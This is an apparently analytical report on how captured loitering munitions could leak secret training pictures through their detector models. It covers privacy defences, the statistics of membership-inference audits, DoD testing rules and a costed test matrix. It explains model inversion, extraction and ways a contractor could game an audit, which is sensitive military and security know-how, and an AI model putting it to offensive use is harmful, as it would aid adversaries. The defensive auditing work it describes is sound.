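Reducing overfitting is the defence with the least drawback, because it also makes the weapon work better. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) reports that overfitting appears to be the main cause of membership leakage and that a model leaks more the longer it trains. The measures against overfitting that Jebreel and colleagues tested reduced the leakage considerably, but they do not guarantee protection for any individual picture.

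A developer can also merge classes, for example by training the network to report "air-defence vehicle" instead of naming the radar. Model inversion would then tend to produce a blend of several vehicles. But the pictures of the radar still influence the weights, and a captor who owns the radar can test whether the network responds to it. The weapon also can no longer choose to attack the radar before a less important vehicle.

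### Synthetic pictures

If a developer trains a model only on computer renderings, an enemy can't recover secret photographs from it. Radar developers increasingly train this way, according to *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures* (2025), partly because few measured radar images are publicly available. But the 3D model used to make the renderings may itself be secret. If an intelligence service worked out the shape of an unannounced launcher from satellite pictures, an enemy could still learn from the detector that the service knew the shape.

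Making synthetic pictures from secret ones is riskier. *k-SALSA* (2023) tested several ways of merging retinal photographs into artificial averages by having an attacker try to match a given photograph to the average it had gone into. Averaging the pixels gave little or no privacy, and no method protected well when it merged only two photographs. Publishing a privacy score with a synthetic dataset can also leak information, even if the score is reassuring. *Synthetic Data* (2024) cites work showing that an attacker can use some of these scores to infer whether a particular record was in the original data.

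The developer can train the image generator itself with differential privacy. The same privacy guarantee then covers any number of pictures it generates and any detector trained only on them. This again lowers accuracy. In *DPImageBench* (2025), classifiers trained on pictures from one such generator reached at best 83.7% accuracy on one dataset, compared with 87.7% when trained on real pictures, and 79.2% on another, compared with 97.5%.

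### Distillation and unlearning

In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" network on the secret pictures and then trains a smaller "student" to imitate its answers. Drone makers may already want to do this so that the model fits on a cheap computer. Zarifzadeh and colleagues list a form of it among proposed defences against membership inference. If the student learns only from the teacher's answers about unclassified pictures, it never processes a secret one. But those answers still depend on the secret pictures, so some information about them can reach the student, which is also meant to recognise everything on the teacher's target list. If the developer also trains the student on the secret pictures, it can memorise them directly.

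A stricter version called PATE adds a formal privacy guarantee. The developer divides the secret pictures among, say, 100 teacher models, which vote on the label for each unclassified picture. Each secret picture can change only one vote, so a little noise in the count hides its influence. This works when there are many pictures, as with tanks, but if there are only 20 pictures of a radar, at least 80 of the teachers will be trained without any.

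Unlearning is meant to remove a picture's influence from a finished model. Retraining from scratch without the picture does this fully but takes as much computation as the original training. Faster methods adjust the existing weights, but the developer then has to show that no trace of the picture remains. Unlearning can even expose more about the picture if the enemy also has an earlier version of the model, because subtracting one set of weights from the other may isolate the changes that removed it.

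## Can a membership-inference audit serve as a pass-or-fail test?

A membership-inference audit can show that a model leaks too much, but it can't prove that the model would be safe in enemy hands. In an audit, the owner attacks its own model before fielding it and counts how many training pictures the attack identifies. To base a decision on that count, the owner has to set a limit in advance and test enough pictures to tell whether the model exceeds it.

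### Why the owner can test better than the enemy

The owner knows which pictures it trained on, so it can check every guess from the attack. It can also train comparison models on the real data with the real settings, whereas a captor has to use its own pictures and guess the settings. An audit should therefore find more than a captor would with the same attack.

The owner can also plant canaries, which are records put into the training data so that testers can measure whether they leak. A tester might prepare 1,000 pictures and toss a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training set. The two groups then differ only by chance, so an attack that reliably tells them apart must be using something the model leaked.

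Without the coin tosses, an attack can appear to succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose the developer trained on summer flights and the tester uses winter flights as the non-members. The network would probably be less confident about snow, so the attack would seem to identify the summer pictures even if the network had memorised none of them. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, propose a correction for already-trained models. They estimate from each record's content alone how likely it is to be a member, and discount the attack's guesses accordingly. This could help a buyer who receives a finished model and knows some of its training pictures. But it works only if the content of the two groups overlaps, which may not be true of summer and winter flights.

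The tester should also try the attack on a model that is certain to leak, such as one trained far too long on a few hundred pictures. If the attack finds nothing there, it is faulty, so finding nothing in the real model is no reassurance.

### Writing the criterion

A contract could require the audit to show, with 95% confidence, that no listed attack identifies 1% or more of the flights in the training data while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of other flights.

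| Part | Example | What the owner has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Protected unit | One flight | Whether the secret is a frame, a flight, a vehicle or a place |
| Attack set | The likelihood-ratio attack, one that reads the weights and one built for detectors | Which attacks to run, and with how many comparison models |
| False-positive rate | At most 0.1% | How reliable a hit would have to be for an enemy to act on it |
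| Allowed true-positive rate | Below 1% | How much exposure to accept |
| Confidence level | 95% | How often to risk passing a model that is over the limit |

A hit from an attack exactly at these limits multiplies the odds of membership by 10. If the ministry with the leaked launcher photograph started with a 1% suspicion, a hit would raise it to about 9%. Officials might accept that for ordinary drone footage but want a lower limit for a picture that could expose an agent.

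The tester should choose the attack's threshold using one set of non-members and measure the false-positive rate on another. Using the same set for both would make the rate look lower than it is.

### How many pictures the test needs

If an attack identifies a share p of all members, the chance that it misses every one of n independent members is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299,

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95%.

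A tester who sees no hits among 299 members can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true-positive rate is below 1%. The false-positive limit of 0.1% is ten times lower, so testing it takes about ten times as many pictures. If about 3,000 non-members produce no false alarms, the tester can conclude with the same confidence that the false-positive rate is below that limit, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.97%. To have 95% confidence in both conclusions at once, the tester needs about 370 members and 3,700 non-members.

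A test that allows no hits will often fail a model that leaks nothing. An attack that flags one picture in a thousand at random has a 26% chance of hitting at least one of 299 members. With 3,000 members, the tester can allow up to 20 hits and still conclude that the hit rate is below 1%, and a model that leaks nothing will almost certainly pass.

A rare class may have too few pictures to show that the attack's success rate is low. If the developer has only 20 pictures of a radar and the attack misses all of them, the tester can conclude only that the rate is below 14%. The developer could instead train 299 models that all include the same picture and count how many reveal it. If none did, the chance that the training method exposes that picture would be below 1%. This would take about 30 hours on one machine if each network took six minutes to train, but a detector would take much longer.

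Video makes a sample look larger than it is. A drone camera films 299 frames in ten seconds, and they all show the same launcher in the same light. If the network memorised the scene, the attack will probably identify most of the frames, and otherwise it will probably miss nearly all of them. Survey statisticians estimate what a clustered sample is worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

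where m is the number of frames per flight and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames from the same flight. If ρ is 0.5, then 3,000 frames from ten flights are worth about as much as 20 independent pictures.

Testing frame by frame can also miss the leak. If the tester leaves one frame out of the training set but keeps the other 299, the network learns the launcher anyway. Its confidence about the missing frame hardly changes, so the attack finds nothing. The tester should include or exclude whole flights, or all the pictures of one launcher. But each flight then counts as only one sample, and few developers can spare 3,700 flights as non-members. With a looser false-positive limit of 1%, they would need only about 370, but a hit would be much weaker evidence.

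### What an audit reveals about ε

Differential privacy limits an attack's true-positive rate for any given false-positive rate. By rearranging that limit, a tester can use an attack's results to calculate the smallest ε that the training could have had:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the true-positive rate is at least 5%, the false-positive rate is at most 0.1% and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln(50) ≈ 3.9. A developer who claimed ε = 1 has therefore made a mistake in the code or the calculation, but one who claimed ε = 8 may be right. An audit gives only a lower bound, so it can never confirm that ε is small.

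An audit has to allow for chance in both rates. An attack that identified 70 of 1,000 members and raised no false alarms on 3,700 non-members would support the figure of 3.9 with 95% confidence, if the results were independent. But the results are not fully independent when they all come from one training run. Traditional audits avoid this problem by training hundreds or thousands of models, which is too expensive for most developers.

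Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proved that a single run can be enough:

1. The tester tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training set.
2. The developer trains the model once.
3. The tester scores every canary, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
4. The tester counts the correct guesses.

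If δ is zero, each guess has at most an e^ε / (e^ε + 1) chance of being right, which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. Suppose the tester gets 180 of 200 guesses right. The simplest estimate of ε is ln(180/20) ≈ 2.2. The lower bound at 95% confidence is about 1.8, which is enough to reject a claim of ε = 1.

Steinke's group tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. At ε = 8, the canaries lowered accuracy from 78% to 76%.

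| ε according to theory | Lower bound from the audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

In these tests the auditor watched every step of training and used artificial canaries designed to be easy to detect, whereas a captor sees only the finished weights. When Steinke and colleagues used ordinary images and only the final model, the bounds were looser, and adding more training data loosened them further. They could not tell whether a finished model leaks less or the available attacks were too weak. Using too many canaries also weakened the audit in this setting, apparently because the network could not memorise them all.

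Later methods produce bounds closer to the theoretical value. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, keep each canary's exact score instead of reducing it to a guess of "in" or "out", and fit one bell curve to each group. At a theoretical ε of 8, they obtained a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for Steinke's method and 4.7 for a later one. Their auditor observes the whole training run, and the bound depends on the scores following bell curves. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) also considers auditors who see only the final model, which is closer to a captor's position.

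### Precedents outside defence

British health researchers already face a similar decision. Trusted research environments are secure computer systems where approved researchers work on confidential records, and staff check everything the researchers want to take out. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free set of tools for checking trained models. The tools warn researchers about risky settings before training, using limits that each environment sets. After training, they attack the model and write a report for the staff, who decide whether to release it.

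One of its attacks is deliberately unrealistic because it learns to recognise members from the model's outputs on the actual training and test records, which no outsider would have. Smith and colleagues included it because staff cannot control which new attacks people will use on a released model. A weapon's developer has the same problem and could run a similar attack, but would also need one that uses the weights, because this one uses only outputs.

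*A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) reports the results of running the likelihood-ratio attack on about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. The attack identified significantly more members than random guessing would in only 451 cases at one low false-positive rate and 97 at a lower one. A tester who treated "not significant" as a pass would have approved nearly everything. However, another measure, which compares the attack's most and least confident guesses, was almost always significant. The models were therefore probably leaking, and the tests at low false-positive rates had too few records to detect it. Three of the six datasets held fewer than 2,000 patients.

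Older rules for releasing statistics do not work well for neural networks. Preen and Smith note that research environments typically require a regression model to have at least ten more records than adjustable parameters. By that rule, a detector with 25.9 million weights would need more than 25.9 million training records.

Practice still varies between environments. Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026) sets out how researchers should assess a model before exporting it. As of December 2025, UK LLC, which holds data from long-running population studies, let researchers bring AI models in but not take them out. HIC in Dundee asks researchers for the model's accuracy statistics and file size, because an unexpectedly large file may contain stored records.

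Companies have also built such tests. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Meta that runs membership, extraction and reconstruction attacks. *Quantifying Reidentification Risk for ML Models* (Agrawal and Book, 2025), from Snap, presented a way to use membership attacks to measure how vulnerable a model is.

*A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Lu, Munoz and colleagues, 2022), which included contributions from researchers at the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, presents a research method for checking privacy claims, not an acceptance rule for weapons. The inversion pipeline by Shumaker and colleagues has numerical limits for low and high risk, but it doesn't test membership.

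A health environment can refuse to release a model or give it only to people who sign an agreement. An expendable munition will reach the enemy sooner or later, so its developer needs a stricter limit. Health records usually come one per patient, so independent samples are easier to get from them than from drone video.

### Objections to the test

A pass covers only the attacks on the list. If an owner had audited the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier with only the simple loss attack, they would have passed, even though the likelihood-ratio attack identified far more than 1% of their training pictures. The owner can leave a margin and give the tester more information than an enemy would have, but cannot know how large the margin should be. When a new attack appears, repeating the audit can show which pictures to treat as exposed and whether to stop fielding the model, but it can't protect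 models in munitions already lost.

An average can also be low even when a few pictures are badly exposed. Suppose a training set has 10,000 independent pictures, 50 of them from a secret sensor, and an attack identifies all 50 and no others. The true-positive rate is 0.5%, so the model passes. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) shows that one-run audits have the same weakness. Its extreme example is a program that publishes one record chosen at random. That record is completely exposed, yet an auditor who has to guess about thousands of records does barely better than chance.

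The owner should therefore set a separate limit for the sensitive group. Even if an attack misses all 50 pictures, the tester can conclude only that the rate for that group is below about 6%. Canaries that closely imitate the secret sensor's pictures would enlarge the sample. The tester can also look for the most exposed individual pictures, but the likelihood-ratio attack flags a different set from run to run. Jebreel and colleagues found that the ranking from most to least exposed was more stable, so averaging the rankings from several runs would give a better list of pictures to remove.

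A contractor who knows the test can tune the model to pass it. If the canaries are obviously mislabelled pictures, the contractor can delete them before training, so the attack finds no trace of them. The government can make the canaries look ordinary, add them before handing over the data, and keep the coin tosses secret. It can also repeat a few so often that any model trained on the full data would memorise them. If the attack finds no trace of those either, somebody has probably removed the canaries. A contractor could also train the network to give similar scores for members and non-members while the weights still hold the pictures, which is another reason to include an attack that reads the weights.

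Repeated attempts make a wrong pass more likely, which is easy to overlook. If a test wrongly passes a leaky model 5% of the time, a contractor who submits ten leaky versions has a 40% chance that at least one passes, so the contract should count every attempt. Testers can also mislead themselves by picking the best of several results. Steinke's group tried several numbers of guesses, reported the best result, and acknowledged that this lowers the confidence level. An acceptance test should fix such choices beforehand.

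A membership audit may also measure the wrong thing. Like differential privacy, it does not cover the target list or the sensor type, so the owner has to test for those secrets separately.

Membership inference is a better guide to reconstruction, because an enemy who can recover a training picture can compare it with a candidate and tell whether the candidate was in the training set. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls membership inference "the most general form of data leakage" for a related reason. But this reasoning works only if the audit tests the same unit that must stay secret. A model could pass a test on single frames and still allow an enemy to reconstruct a launcher that appeared in 300 of them.

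### What a pass and a fail establish

A fail is stronger evidence than a pass. If a sound test shows that an attack identifies more than 1% of the flights, the model leaks more than the owner agreed to accept, and no later discovery will change that. The enemy might be unable to carry out the same attack because it lacks the owner's data. Officials could field the model anyway, but they would be relying on the enemy not having that data.

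Some audit results are inconclusive. Three hits among 299 members are consistent with a true-positive rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.6%, so the tester needs a larger sample. The contract should require the model to stay in the laboratory until the tester has audited that larger sample.

A pass shows, at the stated confidence level, that the listed attacks identified less than the allowed share of the protected units when run with the owner's advantages. Preen and Smith insist that ruling out a model's release is different from declaring the model safe, and weapons developers should make the same distinction. A failed audit can block a model's release, but approval should also depend on which secrets went into the training data and how long they must stay secret.

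## What should a test plan cover when capture is expected?

If a developer expects the enemy to capture a weapon, the test plan should check whether the enemy could extract the model from the hardware and what the model would then reveal about its training data. In the United States, anti-tamper engineers work on preventing extraction, but none of the main public rules clearly makes anyone responsible for testing what an extracted model would reveal.

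### Who tests what

A US weapons program starts with a protection plan. The Department of the Air Force's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2022) reprints the Pentagon's main instruction on this, DoDI 5000.83, with Air Force additions. It warns that "battlefield loss and exports" can expose American technology to reverse engineering. The lead systems engineer has to list threats and countermeasures, plan for possible foreign sales, and follow the anti-tamper directive, DoDD 5200.47E, for technology that will leave US control. The instruction also covers unclassified information that, when combined, could help an adversary "counter, clone, or defeat a warfighting capability". Model theft can fairly be called cloning, but the instruction dates from 2020 and has no separate rules for neural networks.

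Anti-tamper engineering protects only critical program information, which the Pentagon defines narrowly. *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update* (Woods, 2023) excludes sensor data, target locations and unmodified commercial products. A custom detector could therefore qualify for protection, but a secret picture it had memorised probably could not. Engineers set the level of protection for qualifying technology by how much its loss would hurt the US military and how long the military would need to regain its advantage. Experts then review the final design and write a report to help the program decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

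Cybersecurity testers look at the whole system in use. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), their operational tests must include representative users and a realistic environment, and may include hardware, embedded software and cyber threats. That environment does not obviously include a foreign laboratory examining a captured munition. DoDI 5000.83 refers engineers to DoDI 5000.89 for questions about testing, but the reference is partly out of date. A newer instruction has replaced DoDI 5000.89's policy on operational and live-fire testing, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Administrative Changes to DODI 5000.89_DAFI 99-103, Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2025).

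The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for government teams that test datasets, models and systems during development. It says traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components and urges testers to get involved early.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers the later stages, including live-fire testing, which measures whether a system survives attack and destroys its targets. These tests must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". The glossary defines extraction as "retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques", which describes using a model to analyze data rather than stealing the model. A program could therefore meet the requirement without anyone trying to copy its detector.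 "Interrogation", defined as querying a system to obtain information, is closer to model theft, and a tester could use it to justify imitating the detector or inferring what was in its training data. The manual mentions neither anti-tamper nor membership inference, and it does not apply to generative AI, so it does not cover a planning assistant on a captured computer.

DoD's AI cybersecurity tailoring guide names the threats most directly. Its list for deployed systems has 23 entries, including "Extract Model", "Invert Model", "Physical Environment Access" and "Infer Training Data Membership". It recommends the same security measures against all 23, such as encryption, configuration control and monitoring. The guide recommends penetration testing during model development and tamper resistance during design, but its controls for deployed systems include neither. Those controls do include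 restricting physical access, which is easier in a server room than behind enemy lines. The guide also tells owners to destroy the weights when they retire a system, but they no longer control a munition that lands in enemy territory without exploding.

Suppose a loitering munition has three weaknesses. The table shows which testers would have reason to find each one.

| Weakness | Anti-tamper reviewers | AI testers | Cybersecurity assessors |
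|---|---|---|---|
| A captor can get the storage key from the module | Yes, if the program listed the detector as critical | Probably not | Perhaps, if they test with physical access |
| A buyer can imitate the detector by recording its answers | Perhaps | Perhaps, as "interrogation" | The guide lists the threat but no test |
| The weights reveal a secret training picture | Probably not, because sensor data does not qualify | Perhaps, as "interrogation" | The guide lists the threat but no test |

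In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper on buying military AI, US Navy officer Courtney (2026) argues that the Pentagon's AI testing is separate from its AI security rules, so a model could pass its performance tests and still be easy to attack. Courtney states that the testing manual does not require simulated attacks as a formal phase of testing the model. This is correct for model testing, although the live-fire rules do require several kinds of attack.

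Courtney proposes that every model must pass a security test before it moves on. Courtney's list of attacks includes model extraction but not membership inference or reconstruction, so the test could still miss the third weakness in the table. The results would go into the model card, a short document that accompanies the model. For an exported weapon, the seller should withhold those results from the buyer, who could use them to learn which attacks worked.

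In Britain's trusted research environments for health data, the same staff consider both what a model might leak and whether to release it. The Pentagon's rules do not ensure that the same people consider both. A weapons program that copied the British procedure would need to add hardware tests.

### What the law requires

Section 1512 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, gives the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy on securing AI. Courtney lists model extraction among the threats the section names. The section also requires a review of current practice and its gaps. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published about three weeks before the deadline, gave 31 August 2026 as the due date for the findings. It is unclear whether Congress received them on time.

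Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The framework must cover AI systems, their weights and the data used to develop them. It will then become part of the Pentagon's contract rules and of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses how well contractors protect sensitive data. The section sets no deadline for this but requires a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026. The strictest requirements are meant for highly capable systems that would most interest attackers, so a small detector in a cheap drone might not have to meet them. The framework could stop a spy from stealing weights from a contractor's network, but it doesn't test what happens after a drone crashes.

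On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, which was due to begin on 10 November, and started a review to make compliance less burdensome. The review is also supposed to preserve cybersecurity, according to the Washington Examiner. The suspension makes CMMC a less certain way to impose AI requirements on contractors, though the Pentagon can still write those requirements into contracts.

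A rule on testing for leaks might come from section 1533 instead. It creates a team to set standards for assessing AI models, including test procedures and security requirements, but Courtney expects the team's framework only by June 2027. Until then, a program testing for capture has to write its own plan.

### A test matrix for a loitering munition

Suppose the US Army plans to buy 10,000 loitering munitions at $3,000 each, and the maker hopes to sell more to an ally. The munition's detector recognises 12 types of vehicle, and the developer trained it partly on secret pictures. In the invented budgets below, a tester costs $6,000 a week, and the rest of the money pays for munitions, equipment and computing.

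| Enemy's access | Main secret at stake | Test | Time and budget | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One damaged unit | Class names, terrain images, logs | Crash five units and try to read their storage chips | 2 testers, 4 weeks, $70,000 | A list of every readable file | Whether to use the munition over enemy territory |
| One intact unit | The weights | Take control of the computer or read its memory, without the maker's help | 3 testers, 8 weeks, $150,000 | How much of the model the testers recovered, and how quickly | Which protections to fix |
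| 20 intact units | Keys shared across the fleet, secret training pictures | Ruin some units to learn how to open the rest, and attack a copy of the weights supplied by the maker | 5 testers, 26 weeks, $1 million | Time needed to open a second unit, and the share of secret pictures identified | Whether secret pictures may stay in the training data |
| A buyer's unit, with manuals and updates | The detector's mistakes, facts about its training data | Record its answers, train an imitation and compare successive updates | 3 testers, 12 weeks, $250,000 | How often the imitation makes the same mistakes | Whether to export, and with which outputs |

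An enemy can move from the first row to the third quickly. At Ukraine's reported launch rate for the Hornet, Russia could collect 20 intact units in about 18 days if one in a hundred landed intact. A program that tests only what an enemy could learn from a single intact unit is therefore preparing for a situation that may last less than a month.

Five crashes are enough to find a file that the factory left unencrypted, because it will probably be on all five munitions, but far too few to show that automatic erasure works. If all five munitions erase their keys, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 crashes without a failure, and about $900,000 worth of munitions. The program could instead mount the computer on a rig that shakes it and cuts its power hundreds of times, and use a few real crashes to check that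 the rig is realistic.

When an enemy captures several units, the time needed to open the second matters more than the time needed to open the first. If the first takes six weeks and the second takes an afternoon, the protection has delayed the enemy only once. If every munition has its own key and the second also takes six weeks, the enemy can still copy the detector but will struggle to keep up with new versions.

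The buyer's test can be misleading if the testers count only how often the imitation agrees with the original. Two competent detectors will agree on most pictures of tanks, even if neither copied the other. The testers should therefore measure agreement on pictures that the original gets wrong.

In every row, a failed attack shows only that the team did not succeed in the time it had. The report should give the team's size, skills and hours next to the result, or officials may read "not recovered in eight weeks" as "not recoverable".

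### Choices that set the scope

The maker should give the testers the weights on the first day. One team can then try to infer the training data while another tries to break into the hardware, which may save months. The Department of Defense's testing manual already directs test organisations to seek contract terms that give them access to trained parameters and training data. It also requires a set of test pictures that the developer never sees. These would make poor non-members for a membership test, because the manual calls for them to include unfamiliar conditions. Pictures withheld at random from the training collection are better.

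Supplying the weights to testers creates another copy of a model that may contain secrets, so the testers need suitable clearances and a secure laboratory. It can also give officials an excuse to dismiss a bad result by arguing that no enemy would get such help, so the program should agree beforehand that the training-data test assumes the hardware has already failed to protect the weights.

The hardware tests should use munitions taken at random from the production line. A development unit often has open debugging ports and sample keys, so testers may spend weeks finding weaknesses that the finished product lacks. They may also miss factory mistakes, such as copying the same disk image onto every drone. Testers should also use the compiled model that flies, because rounding the weights to 8-bit integers can erase small traces of the training data. Testing the original model as well would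 show how much of the protection comes from rounding. The developer might later lose that protection by switching to a more precise format.

Deciding how often to test is harder. A munition's developer may retrain the detector every month, and the rules don't make clear whether that calls for new tests. DoDI 5000.83 requires engineers to reassess security after any engineering modification or technology refresh, but retraining may not count as either. Under DoD's guide, adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorisation, although the security team still has to check the model. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed a hypothetical AI program through the Pentagon's process for buying software. They found weak or missing guidance on what should trigger retraining, how to trace a model's history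 and how to govern its training data.

One option is to test the training pipeline, meaning the code, settings and rules for choosing data, and then trust every model it produces. This saves a lot of work, but according to the testing manual, the same training data can produce different models on different runs. A setting that was safe with 10,000 pictures may also lead the network to memorise the pictures in a new class that has only 20.

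A sensible compromise is to test the pipeline fully once and run a short membership attack on every release. The program would repeat the full test whenever the developer changes the architecture, the training settings or the source of the pictures, or adds a class with very few examples. Testers should also occasionally attack two successive releases together, since the enemy will probably capture both.

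Finally, the program has to record the risk it decides to accept. DoD's guide tells teams to track unresolved weaknesses in a plan of action with milestones until they fix them. This works for a missing software update, but not for a memorised picture in a munition the enemy already holds, which nobody can fix. The record for such a picture should state who supplied it, how long it must stay secret, which attacks the testers tried and how many munitions are missing. The agency that supplied the picture should also sign the record, since it bears most of the loss.

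The anti-tamper result belongs in the same record, so that officials can compare the expected delay with how long the pictures must stay secret.

### Can a cheap weapon wait for the tests?

One objection is that this testing takes too long. The third row of the matrix lasts 26 weeks, and a developer who releases a new model every month would field about six in that time. Soldiers would meanwhile have to fight without the weapon or with an older one. Courtney reports that the US services already take three to six months or longer to authorise software. In a January 2026 memorandum, the defence secretary called for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of release, asserting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum also sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute, so a program in a hurry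 might avoid a test required only by a Pentagon manual.

The cost of testing is a weaker objection than the time it takes. The whole matrix costs $1.47 million. Spread over 10,000 munitions, that is $147 each, or about 5% of the price of a munition. For an order of 1,000, it would be nearly half the price, so makers of small batches would have to share test results for common hardware such as the Jetson.

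Much of the delay is also avoidable. The hardware and start-up software change less often than the model, so one set of break-in tests can serve many releases. The Army can field the munition while the longest tests continue, provided that nothing in the model would do lasting harm if it leaked. Before the first flight over enemy territory, the program could manage with five steps:

1. List every file on a munition from the production line, and delete whatever it does not need in order to work.
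2. Check that the factory has burned the fuses, encrypted the storage and replaced the sample keys, and that the start-up software is current.
3. Crash one munition and try to read its storage chip.
4. Run a membership attack on the compiled weights, with a separate result for the most sensitive group of pictures and whole flights as the unit.
5. Write down what the enemy would learn if it had the weights, and have a named official accept that risk.

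Two testers could probably finish in two weeks for about $40,000, or $4 per munition. Each retrained model would need only the first and fourth steps, plus an update to the record if the result changed. An export version would also need the imitation test, because the buyer can start recording the model's answers on the day of delivery.

This minimum leaves out any serious attempt to extract the weights from an intact munition. The fifth step compensates by assuming the enemy will extract them, which is prudent for a weapon that will be captured in dozens. The fourth step can catch a model that leaks badly, but a few dozen sensitive pictures are too few to show that a model is safe when its secrets must be kept for a long time.

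Courtney suggests matching the speed of certification to the risk, with 72 hours for office software, 15 days for tools such as logistics planners, and a full process for autonomous weapons and targeting. That makes sense for safety, since a cheap munition can kill the wrong people as easily as an expensive one. For capture, it is better to sort weapons by their training data. A detector trained on public pictures of trucks needs only the minimum set of tests, even if it flies in a lethal weapon. One trained on satellite pictures that must stay secret for decades should go through the full matrix before it is fielded.

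If the Army can't wait, the developer can train a version without the satellite pictures and field that first. The version with the pictures can follow if it passes, but the developer should train it separately, so that an enemy who captures both can't isolate what the pictures added just by subtracting one model from the other.
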